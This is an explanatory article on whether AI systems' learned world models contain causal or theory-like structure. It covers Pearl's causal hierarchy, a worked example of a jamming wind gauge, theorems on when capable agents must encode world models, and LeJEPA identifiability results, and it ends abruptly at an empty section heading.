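# Whether world models learned by AI systems contain causal or theory-like structure

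## What would count as a causal or theory-like model

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that an AI system can use to predict what happens there. Researchers disagree about whether systems that learn only by predicting data acquire such models, and about how much the models contain. At one extreme, a system might store only the regularities of its training data, such as which words follow which or which pixels go with which label. At the other, it might also represent what produced the data, including the causes and why some records are wrong or missing. The two systems would often make the same predictions on familiar data, but their predictions would differ when conditions change, because a regularity can break while most of the causes behind it stay the same.

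### How prediction trains a network

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple connected units ("neurons"). A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers first do this with billions or trillions of examples, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training. In pre-training, a language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images.

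The training algorithm scores the network's predictions only against the training data, not against the world. If a training document contains a falsehood, the network lowers its error by predicting the falsehood. Lowering the error may or may not also produce a representation of the events the data records.

### What produced the data

The data-generating process consists of the events behind the training data and the measuring, reporting and selecting that turned those events into records. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, separate these two parts, writing W for the world, α for the "observation function" that records it, and X for the resulting data. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, W contains people with pens trying to draw one of ten figures, and α contains the cameras and the digitisation. A latent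 variable is a quantity that influences the data but does not appear in it. For example, a reviewer's mood affects the wording of a product review, but the dataset does not record it.

A network can score well without representing any of this. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training set, lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, and the network learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. This is a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives right answers on familiar data without representing what produces them. Heuristics can fail under distribution shift, a change between training and use in the process that produces the data. If a clinic began photographing every mole with a ruler, the rule would no longer help tell malignant moles from benign ones, even though nothing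 about skin cancer had changed.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu defines it as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the representation must recover the latent variables of the data-generating process, up to a permitted transformation. Mitchell reproduces a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who sorts models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns only memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Saying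 that a network has a world model therefore conveys little without specifying which questions the model can answer.

### Three levels of causal question

The question about the heavier Sun is a causal one. Causal questions come in grades, and the standard grading is that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, have a medical example that runs through all three:

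- Association: how likely is heart failure, given a patient's blood pressure and other measurements? In symbols, P(y | x).
- Intervention: how would the probability of heart failure change if doctors persuaded the patient to exercise regularly? Here somebody sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)).
- Counterfactual: would this particular patient have suffered heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier? Pearl writes P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

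A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer observational and interventional ones, but the reverse does not hold. No amount of passive observation can answer interventional questions without assumptions about causes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with storks, whose frequency predicts birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and the same data fit all three explanations. Experiments, in turn, do not settle counterfactual questions, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time.

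A structural causal model (SCM) supplies the missing assumptions. It is a set of variables with a rule for how each arises from its causes, and researchers draw it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Each rule has the form X<sub>i</sub> := f<sub>i</sub>(PA<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>), where PA<sub>i</sub> is the set of variables with an arrow into X<sub>i</sub>, and U<sub>i</sub> is unexplained noise. An intervention on a variable replaces its rule with a constant. Researchers answer a counterfactual question by inferring the noise, or its probable values, from what happened, then changing one rule and running the model again with the same noise. A single SCM is therefore enough to answer questions at all three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining.

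Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning was limited to association, whatever its objective, because it optimised some property of the observed data. The argument is hard to fault for a learner that receives only passive observations and makes no causal assumptions. It applies less clearly to language models because, as Zhu points out, their training text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. The text therefore contains reports of interventions, even though the model performed none.

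### What "theory-like" adds to "causal"

Theory-like structure is a compact set of unobserved quantities and rules, reused across tasks, from which many different observations follow. A causal model can lack this structure if it is just a long list of unconnected arrows. The philosopher David Freeborn illustrates theory-like structure with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could list where Mars had been and interpolate between the entries. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipse from an inverse-square force, using laws that also apply to cannonballs.

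Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the idea of compactness exact with a formula from information theory. A hypothesis H compresses data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest adequate description. Stating the hypothesis, and then whatever it leaves unexplained, must take less room than listing the data item by item. A look-up table fails this test. Passing it is not enough, though, since the ruler rule compresses the lesion photographs too. Freeborn therefore also requires that the regularity persist when irrelevant features change.

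Reuse means keeping the parts of a model that still hold in a new setting. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, each with an altitude and an average temperature. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, but the physical rule by which altitude affects temperature is nearly the same. A learner that stores "how common each altitude is" and "temperature given altitude" separately can keep the second part when it moves to the other country's data. If it instead stores "how common each temperature is" and "altitude given temperature", it probably has to relearn both. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small changes in the data distribution generally alter only a few causal mechanisms. If they are right, a model whose parts match those mechanisms should need little data to adapt.

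Psychologists describe human learning in similar terms. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues describe children's "intuitive theories" of objects and of other minds, which have entities, abstract principles and a causal structure like that of a scientific theory. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes learners who infer the causal graph of the system in front of them and, at a more abstract level, a "framework theory" of categories and laws, for instance that chemicals cause diseases and diseases produce symptoms. They pool evidence for the framework theory across many systems.

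A theory of some data must also explain how the measurements arise. Pearl notes that data commonly go missing because respondents skip questions, sensors fade as conditions change, or patients drop out of trials for unknown reasons. The usual statistical corrections assume that data go missing at random. A causal model of why they go missing shows when an analyst can still recover the true relationship between variables.

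### A gauge that jams

An invented weather station illustrates these ideas together. Wind blows half the time. A gauge jams 10% of the time, regardless of the weather. It reads "no wind" when jammed and is correct otherwise. Trees move with probability 0.9 when there is wind and 0.1 when there isn't. In the structural causal model (SCM) of this station, wind and jamming have no causes inside the model, the gauge's reading depends on both, and the trees' movement depends only on the wind.

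One morning the gauge reads "no wind" and the trees are moving. Four hidden situations need checking.

| Hidden situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of "no wind" and moving trees | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, gauge working | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind, gauge jammed | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Calm, gauge working | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Calm, gauge jammed | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.095, so the probability of wind is 0.045/0.095, about 0.47, and the probability of a jam is 0.050/0.095, about 0.53. Then a technician opens the gauge and finds it jammed. This rules out both rows with a working gauge, and the probability of wind rises to 0.045/0.050, which is 0.9. A jammed gauge gives the same reading whether or not there is wind, so only the trees are still evidence about the wind.

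Two learners trained on past records in which an observer had also noted the true wind, and no record mentioned jams. One learner stored only the correlation, in a table that gives the probability of wind for each combination of reading and trees. Its entry for a "no wind" reading with moving trees is 0.47. The technician's news matches nothing in the table, so this learner stays at 0.47. The other learner models the gauge as a device that can jam, so it moves to 0.9. Their predictions on the old records are identical, so no test that draws only on those records can distinguish them.

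The comparison works only if the news was not already in the training records. If the records had included a column for jams, a larger table would contain the entry 0.9, and a right answer would not show whether the learner had a model. An experimenter must therefore know what was in the training data to tell which kind of learner they have.

The station example also shows how much the three levels can differ. Seeing the gauge read "no wind" lowers the probability of wind from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Holding the needle at "no wind" by hand leaves that probability at 0.5. On the puzzling morning, before the technician arrives, the counterfactual question is what the gauge would have read if it had been working. The answer is "wind" with probability 0.47, because a working gauge matches the weather.

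Without the observer, the wind is latent. A rival model then fits the records of gauge and trees equally well. In this model, the gauge never jams, wind blows 45% of the time, and trees move in about 17% of calm hours (0.095/0.55) instead of the true 10%. The model reproduces the frequency of every combination in the records, yet it gives a zero probability of wind on that morning. Latent variables are identifiable if the available data and training objective determine them, up to harmless relabelling. Here they do not, so the learner's conclusion will depend on extra evidence or on its inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. A second gauge that jams independently would provide such evidence, because whenever it read "wind" while the first gauge read "no wind", the first must have jammed.

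### Four questions to keep apart

For the structure to be present, activity somewhere in the network must track whether the gauge has jammed. Accurate output does not show this, as Li and colleagues note, because a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly. Researchers instead train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues require that the probe be simple, typically linear, and that an equally simple probe on the raw input fail. If the probe on the raw input succeeds, the structure may already have been in the data. Counts of which words occur together, for example, already contain a rough linear model of some social and geographical facts. A similar check applies to the output, since a network whose task is to report sentiment will unsurprisingly represent sentiment.

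Even a genuine representation may play no part in what the network does. It could sit in one region of the internal activity while the output depends only on another. To find out whether the structure is used, researchers make an activation edit: they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron reflected the sentiment of the text. When the experimenters fixed it at one, the network produced positive continuations, and at zero, negative ones. (Getting a system to report what it represents is a separate problem.)

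A model can also represent source reliability, which is how often a given source is correct. The gauge's reliability depends on the reading. "Wind" is always right, and "no wind" is right about 91% of the time. A network could represent wind and trees accurately and still treat every reading as fact. It could still satisfy Li and colleagues' criteria for a world model, because those criteria concern W and do not require any representation of α. Training by prediction gives the network some incentive to represent reliability as well when faults persist. If jams last for days, a run of "no wind" readings beside moving trees helps to predict the next reading. Representing a jam does not improve prediction if each one is an isolated accident.

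The remaining question is whether the model still works after conditions change. Suppose the gauge ages and starts jamming half the time. The correct answer for "no wind" with moving trees rises from 0.47 to 0.82. A learner that stores the jam rate as a separate quantity can correct its predictions by changing that one number. The learner with the table must relearn both of its "no wind" entries from new cases. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which work for only some states of the world, and suspect that nobody will find anything better in general-purpose systems. So the answers to the other three questions could all be yes on familiar data, and the model could still fail after a change.

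### Whether such a model amounts to understanding

Even if a network did well on all four counts, some philosophers and AI researchers would hesitate to say that it understood the weather station. Mitchell regards "understanding" as an ill-defined word, but she thinks one key ingredient of it in humans is mental world models, which she defines as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure and yield predictions. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model, which they define as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which the states change, is not enough to show that a system understands. They do not deny that AI systems can understand.

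Gupta and Pruthi's best case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. Somebody sets out 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one. Chains of falling dominoes test for divisors, and a certain stretch falls only if they find one. Someone using a model that tracks every domino could explain why that stretch never falls only by saying that its neighbours never fell either. The illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime. Following Henri Poincaré, Gupta and Pruthi also point out that a person can check each step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order. Their last case is Niels Bohr's atom. On Karl Popper's view, someone who can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits has not understood the theory unless they know that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light in sharp spectral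 lines.

Gupta and Pruthi consider and reject the obvious reply, which is to let the world model contain "641 is prime" as one of its states. They argue that if states can hold any abstraction, the framework can accommodate every case and loses its explanatory value. In the published reviews of their paper, one referee found this circular, objecting that world models fail to capture understanding because the paper defines them too narrowly. The same referee asked why a state for primality should threaten falsifiability at all.

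The referee has the stronger argument, at least about the dominoes, because an experimenter can test whether a given network represents primality. The experimenter can name the variable in advance, use only a simple probe, check that the probe fails on the raw input, and edit the network's activity to see whether the prediction changes. The network can fail at any of these steps. Mitchell's definition also handles the domino case better than Gupta and Pruthi's own, because it requires compression, and "the number is prime" explains which stretch falls far more briefly than a record of every domino. Bohr's atom is a harder case. A model that includes how atoms produce spectral lines covers part of what Popper wanted, the link from hidden quantities to measurements. But even a perfect model of the atom could leave out the failure of earlier theories that made Bohr's odd assumption worth making,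 because that is knowledge about physicists.

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, which makes the dispute less stark. On this account, a system understands a property of its target to the extent that it holds an adequate model, tracks the property without memorising it, and can derive predictions from the model through a stable connection to the target. Causal understanding would also require the model to capture what happens under interventions. Freeborn argues that deep networks often do meet the basic standard, but in a "fractured" way, with competence spread over locally reliable fragments and few principles that hold throughout. This is a milder criticism than the claim that networks hold only collections of heuristics, and experiments can test both.

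## What mathematical proofs say about when a world model must be learned

Two kinds of theorem address whether a learner has to acquire a world model. Theorems about performance show what an agent's behaviour must contain if the agent copes with many changes or reaches many goals. Theorems about training objectives show which internal representations score best on a given objective. The theorems about performance hold for any architecture and any training method, but they assume an extremely competent agent. The theorems about training objectives don't need such an agent, but they assume a world with an unusually simple structure.

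### From coping with change to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent needs a causal model to adapt to new conditions, or whether some other inductive bias would do. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the environment. The rule that turns its observations into decisions is its policy. Regret is the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance:

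δ = (expected payoff of the best policy) − (expected payoff of the agent's policy).

The environment then shifts. Each shift consists of "local" interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, for instance by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and a different one otherwise. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Being told makes the task easier, so the agent would need at least the same knowledge if it had to work out the shift for itself.

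The proof rests on two main assumptions. First, the decision must not influence the environment, so the proof covers classifying a photograph but not steering a robot. Second, the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise an agent could ignore the environment. Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that an outsider who sees the agent's decisions under every mixture of local interventions can reconstruct the causal graph over all the variables that influence the payoff, together with its probabilities. The outsider has to know the payoff rule and the list of variables, but needs no access to the agent's internals. If the agent has zero regret, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable changes only the spread of the payoff and never its average, so the best decision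 never depends on that variable.

The weather station from the previous section illustrates the reconstruction. Suppose an agent bets on whether the trees will move, without seeing anything, and wins one point if it is right. The outsider announces a mixed shift in which somebody forces a wind with probability q and otherwise holds the trees still. Wind moves the trees with probability 0.9, so the chance of movement is 0.9q, and the best bet switches from "still" to "moving" when 0.9q = 0.5, at q = 0.556. The outsider sees only where the agent switches, and divides 0.5 by 0.556 to recover the 0.9. A second round, which mixes forced calm with shaking the trees by hand, gives 0.1 for the chance of movement in calm air. The two chances differ, so the causal graph has an arrow from wind to trees. Causal graphs of this kind have no loops, so there is no arrow back. Another round that leaves the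 wind alone gives the frequency of wind.

If the agent can have a regret of up to 0.05 in every shifted environment, it may bet either way whenever the expected payoffs of the two bets differ by 0.05 or less, which happens for q between 0.528 and 0.583. The outsider's estimate of the 0.9 can then be anywhere from 0.857 to 0.947. Halving the regret roughly halves this error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error bound on the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The reconstructed graph omits weak causal links, because an outsider cannot tell a small effect from an error of the same size. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's error.

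Their example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching what happens, so making good decisions there requires knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem also covers measuring instruments, including faulty ones. If the agent reads the gauge before it bets, the gauge influences the payoff through the bet, so it belongs to the part of the graph that the outsider can reconstruct. An agent that kept its regret low under every intervention on the wind, gauge and trees would have to encode how the gauge responds to the wind. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that introduce selection bias by changing which cases enter the data, such as when records go missing non-randomly, because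 these shifts are not interventions on the existing variables.

The original result covered only decisions that do not affect the environment. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). The requirement that an agent be robust to a very large set of shifts is harder to relax. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that withstands fewer shifts to encode part of the causal graph, but they do not prove how much.

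### From reaching goals to a model of what actions do

An agent can also be general by reaching many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the world model is an approximation of this table.

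A goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, or a choice between such lists. For example, a repair robot might have to either complete a fixed series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest list. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The failure rate δ serves as the measure of regret.

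The outsider recovers the table with either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The outsider asks the agent to pull it ten times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent must commit to one option with its first action, so the outsider can see which it is pursuing. When r = 6, "more than six" is the better option, with a 0.65 chance of success. When r = 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 0.62 chance. When the agent switches options between these two values of r, the outsider can infer that the median number of openings is seven and that the probability is therefore near 0.7. More pulls give a finer estimate.

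For any competent agent, the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lever, with a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. With a failure rate of 50% and a depth of 1,001, the bound is about 0.03. The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. For an outcome with probability 0.001, a depth of 101 and no failures, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A highly capable agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events.

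Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. To make the door open on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, and the probability itself is irrelevant. The behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind puts no limits on the transition probabilities. (A language model in pre-training is a different case, since it outputs probabilities for the next token and does not just choose one.)

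They tested the recovery on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption because each failed completely on some goals. The average error in the recovered table was still low, and it shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate given in the theorem. At least in simple settings, the method works with agents that do well on average but fail completely on a few goals.

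Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose the state is whether the wind is blowing and whether the trees are moving at the same hour, and the agent can wait or move to another hill. To plan, the agent needs to know how likely each combination of wind and tree movement is after each action. Whether wind moves trees or trees make wind doesn't matter for any goal, because the probabilities are the same either way. It starts to matter when somebody holds the trees still, which changes the environment. A system can therefore be flexible about tasks without knowing what causes what within a single moment. Richens and colleagues also suggest that agents might be ranked by what their abilities imply about their causal knowledge, much as Pearl ranked questions.

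### Agents that err, gamble or see only part of the world

The 2025 theorem requires a single failure rate to cover every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, no failure rate below 100% covers them all for a deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and is less than optimal. The earlier theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but one weak spot, perhaps in a part of the environment that the agent never visits, can make its guarantee useless.

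Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best achievable success rate depends on a single probability P, such as the chance that a key opens a door, and check how the agent chooses between them. If the transition passes and the failure rate on these goals is below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The newer bound shrinks faster with depth than the 2025 bound. In the paper's experiments, at a depth of 100, the 2025 bound allowed an error of 5.31 percentage points, while the newer one allowed 0.67.

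However, the certification needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. An auditor can use the certification to check whether an agent's behaviour fits a fact the auditor already knows, but not to learn that fact from the agent. Lu and colleagues show why some such independent information is necessary. For any agent that does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. An outsider who sees only the behaviour could mistake an incompetent agent in the real world for a competent agent in the false one.

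They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with an explicit table that the experimenters had estimated from random walks. The experiment therefore shows that certification can find the accurate parts of a model in agents that were built with one.

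*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions from the 2025 theorem, namely that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state. Randomising agents still reveal the transition table if their failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing about the table. Cifuentes also found a version for deterministic agents that needs only the far smaller set of goals with two options, and its error shrinks roughly as log n / n.

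The result on partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems paradoxical. This is possible because the goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After choosing its first action, the agent can do no better on the proof's goals than to wander at random. It uses its knowledge only in that first choice, when it must judge which option is more likely to come true. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without any model of the world. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden world an optimal agent must encode in less extreme cases.

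That open question matters for systems that learn from records. Pre-training scores a network only on its predictions of the readings, not of the wind itself. This resembles the case where goals are stated in terms of observations, and no one has yet proved that a system must model anything hidden to achieve such goals.

In the 2024 proof the agent is told which shift has occurred, whereas Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that has to infer the conditions from its own experience and remember them. Suppose two environments call for incompatible actions in a state that looks the same in both. An agent with the same memory in both would act the same way and go wrong in one of them. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent close enough to optimal in both must arrive at that state with different memory contents, and they put a lower limit on the difference. For example, suppose a wind gauge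 stays jammed for days. If a reading of "no wind" calls for one decision when the gauge works and another when it is jammed, an agent that decides well in both situations must have some record of the jam in memory.

This was tested in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork, and where the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in one of two versions. Always committing to one arm would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because contradictory training signals often left it unable to commit to either arm. An agent that could see its last three steps reached 88%, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. A linear probe for whether the controls were swapped was at chance on the first visit to the fork, when no agent had evidence of which version it was in. After the agents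 had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for those with memory, and still at chance for the one without.

A second theorem in the paper shows that if an agent's memory is enough to predict the agent's best possible score on a family of test goals about the next state, then some decoder can turn that memory into approximate transition probabilities. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since the score on such a goal is itself an average over next states. The theorem about distinct memories assumes less but also proves less, since a single bit recording whether the controls are swapped would satisfy it.

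### Why a perfect predictor can still have the causes wrong

The results so far apply to agents tested under interventions or on goals they pursue by acting. A network in pre-training often has only recorded observations. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, limits what can be inferred from such data. As Richens and Everitt state it, even knowing every observational probability is almost always insufficient to answer all questions about the effects of interventions.

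Two models can predict the same observations but disagree about the effect of an intervention. Suppose that in the true model the wind blows half the time, and the trees move with probability 0.9 in wind and 0.1 in calm. In a rival model the trees move on their own half the time, and wind arises with probability 0.9 when they move and 0.1 when they don't. Both models predict wind with moving trees 45% of the time, calm with still trees 45% of the time, and each of the other two combinations 5% of the time. If somebody shakes the trees, however, the true model leaves the probability of wind at 0.5, while the rival raises it to 0.9. No quantity of such records can show which model is true, and a larger network can't either, because the records don't contain that information.

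When the original data leave the direction of a causal arrow open, a learner needs an added assumption or a different kind of data. The assumption might be that each effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise. The data can come from interventions or a second environment, and unlabelled data from a changed environment can reveal the direction. Suppose the wind becomes more frequent and the learner gets new records of the trees alone. The trees will move more often if wind moves trees, but if trees made wind, a change to the wind alone would not affect their movement.

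Together with the 2024 theorem, this implies that if the training data and the learner's assumptions do not determine the causal graph, no training method can reliably produce an agent that stays close to optimal under all local shifts, because such an agent must encode that graph. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of transferring to new conditions. It is probably the most useful result from the work on performance, because it constrains real systems without requiring them to perform well. Language models might still learn the graph, since their training text contains reports of other people's interventions.

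### When a training objective does recover the hidden variables

Proofs that start from a training objective have to assume something about the world to get around this obstacle. One recent family of proofs concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn by making their internal representations of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, agree with each other, without trying to reconstruct the pixels. A network could achieve perfect agreement by representing everything as the same point. A version called LeJEPA prevents this by pushing the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a cloud equally wide in every direction.

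Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, suppose that the world consists of N hidden quantities z, each independent of the others and with a Gaussian distribution. From one moment to the next they drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much persists. An unknown and possibly very tangled function g turns z into the observation, and the network f turns the observation into a representation. The theorem concerns the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)). Among all maps whose output has the standard Gaussian distribution, the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z) is smallest exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. At the optimum, the network has undone the tangle and recovered all the hidden quantities, apart from the orientation of the axes.

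The reason is that nonlinear features lose correlation over time faster than linear ones. Any well-behaved function of a Gaussian quantity splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between two moments, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes a representation less correlated from one moment to the next, and training penalises this.

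The guarantee also weakens gradually, so a network slightly short of the optimum still has a representation close to a rotation of the true hidden quantities. However, Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent hidden quantities, stable statistics and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only in the Gaussian one. They checked their proofs by computer, but assumed some standard lemmas from the literature.

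Their experiments show that recovery of the hidden quantities depends heavily on how the data was generated. On synthetic data, recovery was nearly perfect with up to 2,048 hidden quantities. They then trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear readout recovered up to 95% of the variance in the angles. When the images came from recordings of a controller pursuing goals, it never recovered more than 50%. The two sets of images differed only in how the arm moved. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to non-Gaussian angles alone. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by something like a random walk. Most existing video and text comes from people pursuing goals, which is the less favourable case.

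The leftover rotation matters because it can make each learned coordinate a mixture of several true quantities. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of both objects, a command to change that coordinate moves both. No statistic of the representations can reveal the mixing, because they follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged.

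Their solution uses the pattern of which hidden quantities affect which observed variables. Suppose position affects sensors 1 and 2, and colour affects sensor 3, making three links in total. If a rotation blends position and colour, each blend affects all three sensors, making six links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each hidden quantity separately, up to sign and order, provided that no two affect exactly the same set of observed variables and that their effects do not cancel out. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. Wind and jamming would pass this test because wind affects both the gauge and the trees, while a jam affects only the gauge. Researchers can apply the method without labels to a network that is already trained.

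The weather station fails for other reasons. To reach the optimum in either theorem, a network must be able to recover the hidden quantities completely from the observation, however scrambled they are. A jammed gauge destroys information, so no network can recover them all from a "no wind" reading with moving trees. Both theorems also assume that the hidden quantities are independent of one another, so there are no causal arrows between them to discover. The theorems therefore give conditions under which a network recovers the variables of a world, but not the causal structure among them. Klindt and colleagues suggest studying that structure in later work, with an agent's actions serving as the interventions.

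### A model in the behaviour and a model in the network

Klindt and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues prove results about what is inside a network, but most theorems about performance do not. Richens and Everitt, for example, conclude that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anything that follows from the causal model also follows from a complete list of the agent's decisions under all shifts. Agents with very different internal mechanisms could meet this condition.

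Two agents can make identical bets on the trees using different stored information. One stores the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and calculates its bets from them. The other stores a long list of switching points, such as 0.556 for the mixture of forced wind and trees held still, and 0.5 for the mixture of forced wind and forced calm. Because their bets are identical, the outsider reconstructs the same graph from both. Suppose a storm then strips the leaves, lowering the chance of movement in wind from 0.9 to 0.6, and the agents are not told. The first agent only has to correct that one number for its switching points to move to 0.833 and 0.8, while the second must relearn every entry on its list. Only the first agent has theory-like structure, but queries about the original shifts could not have revealed this difference.

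A list that covered every possible shift would be impossibly long, so a finite network that met the premises would have to compress somehow. This makes a compact model likely, but that argument depends on limited capacity and is not part of the theorems. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also argue that the model must be present in the network's internal activity, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true only in a loose sense, because the outsider builds the table from answers to many different goals, and the activity during any one of them only has to carry the answer to that goal. The rest could be spread across the weights in a form that no simple probe would find.

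The theorems' premises are also hard to verify. No existing system has been shown to have low regret under every local intervention on its environment, and nobody could run all the tests. For a language model, it isn't even clear what the variables or the payoff would be. Because the theorems are conditional, a system's failure under some shifts does not imply that it lacks a model, since it may have a good model and plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate an agent's knowledge for this reason, and that a probe might detect knowledge that the method misses. Getting a system to report its model honestly raises further problems, which have their own impossibility theorems.

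Richens and colleagues nevertheless object, in a footnote, to the usual alternative of editing a network's activations. They argue that inferring a world model from consistent responses to such edits assumes good behaviour under interventions, and hence a causal model, from the start. This objection would defeat a proof that used such consistency as a premise, but it is much weaker against an experiment, where the consistency is a result. The researcher doesn't know beforehand whether the output will change to match the edit, and in a network that had stored only a list of answers, it often would not.

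## Inspecting models trained on games and simple processes

Examining a network's internal activity can test for a world model more directly than theorems about behaviour can. Researchers mostly do this with small networks trained on artificial worlds, such as board games and simulated springs, where they know the true state at every moment and can compare it with the activity inside the network.

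### Training, probing and editing

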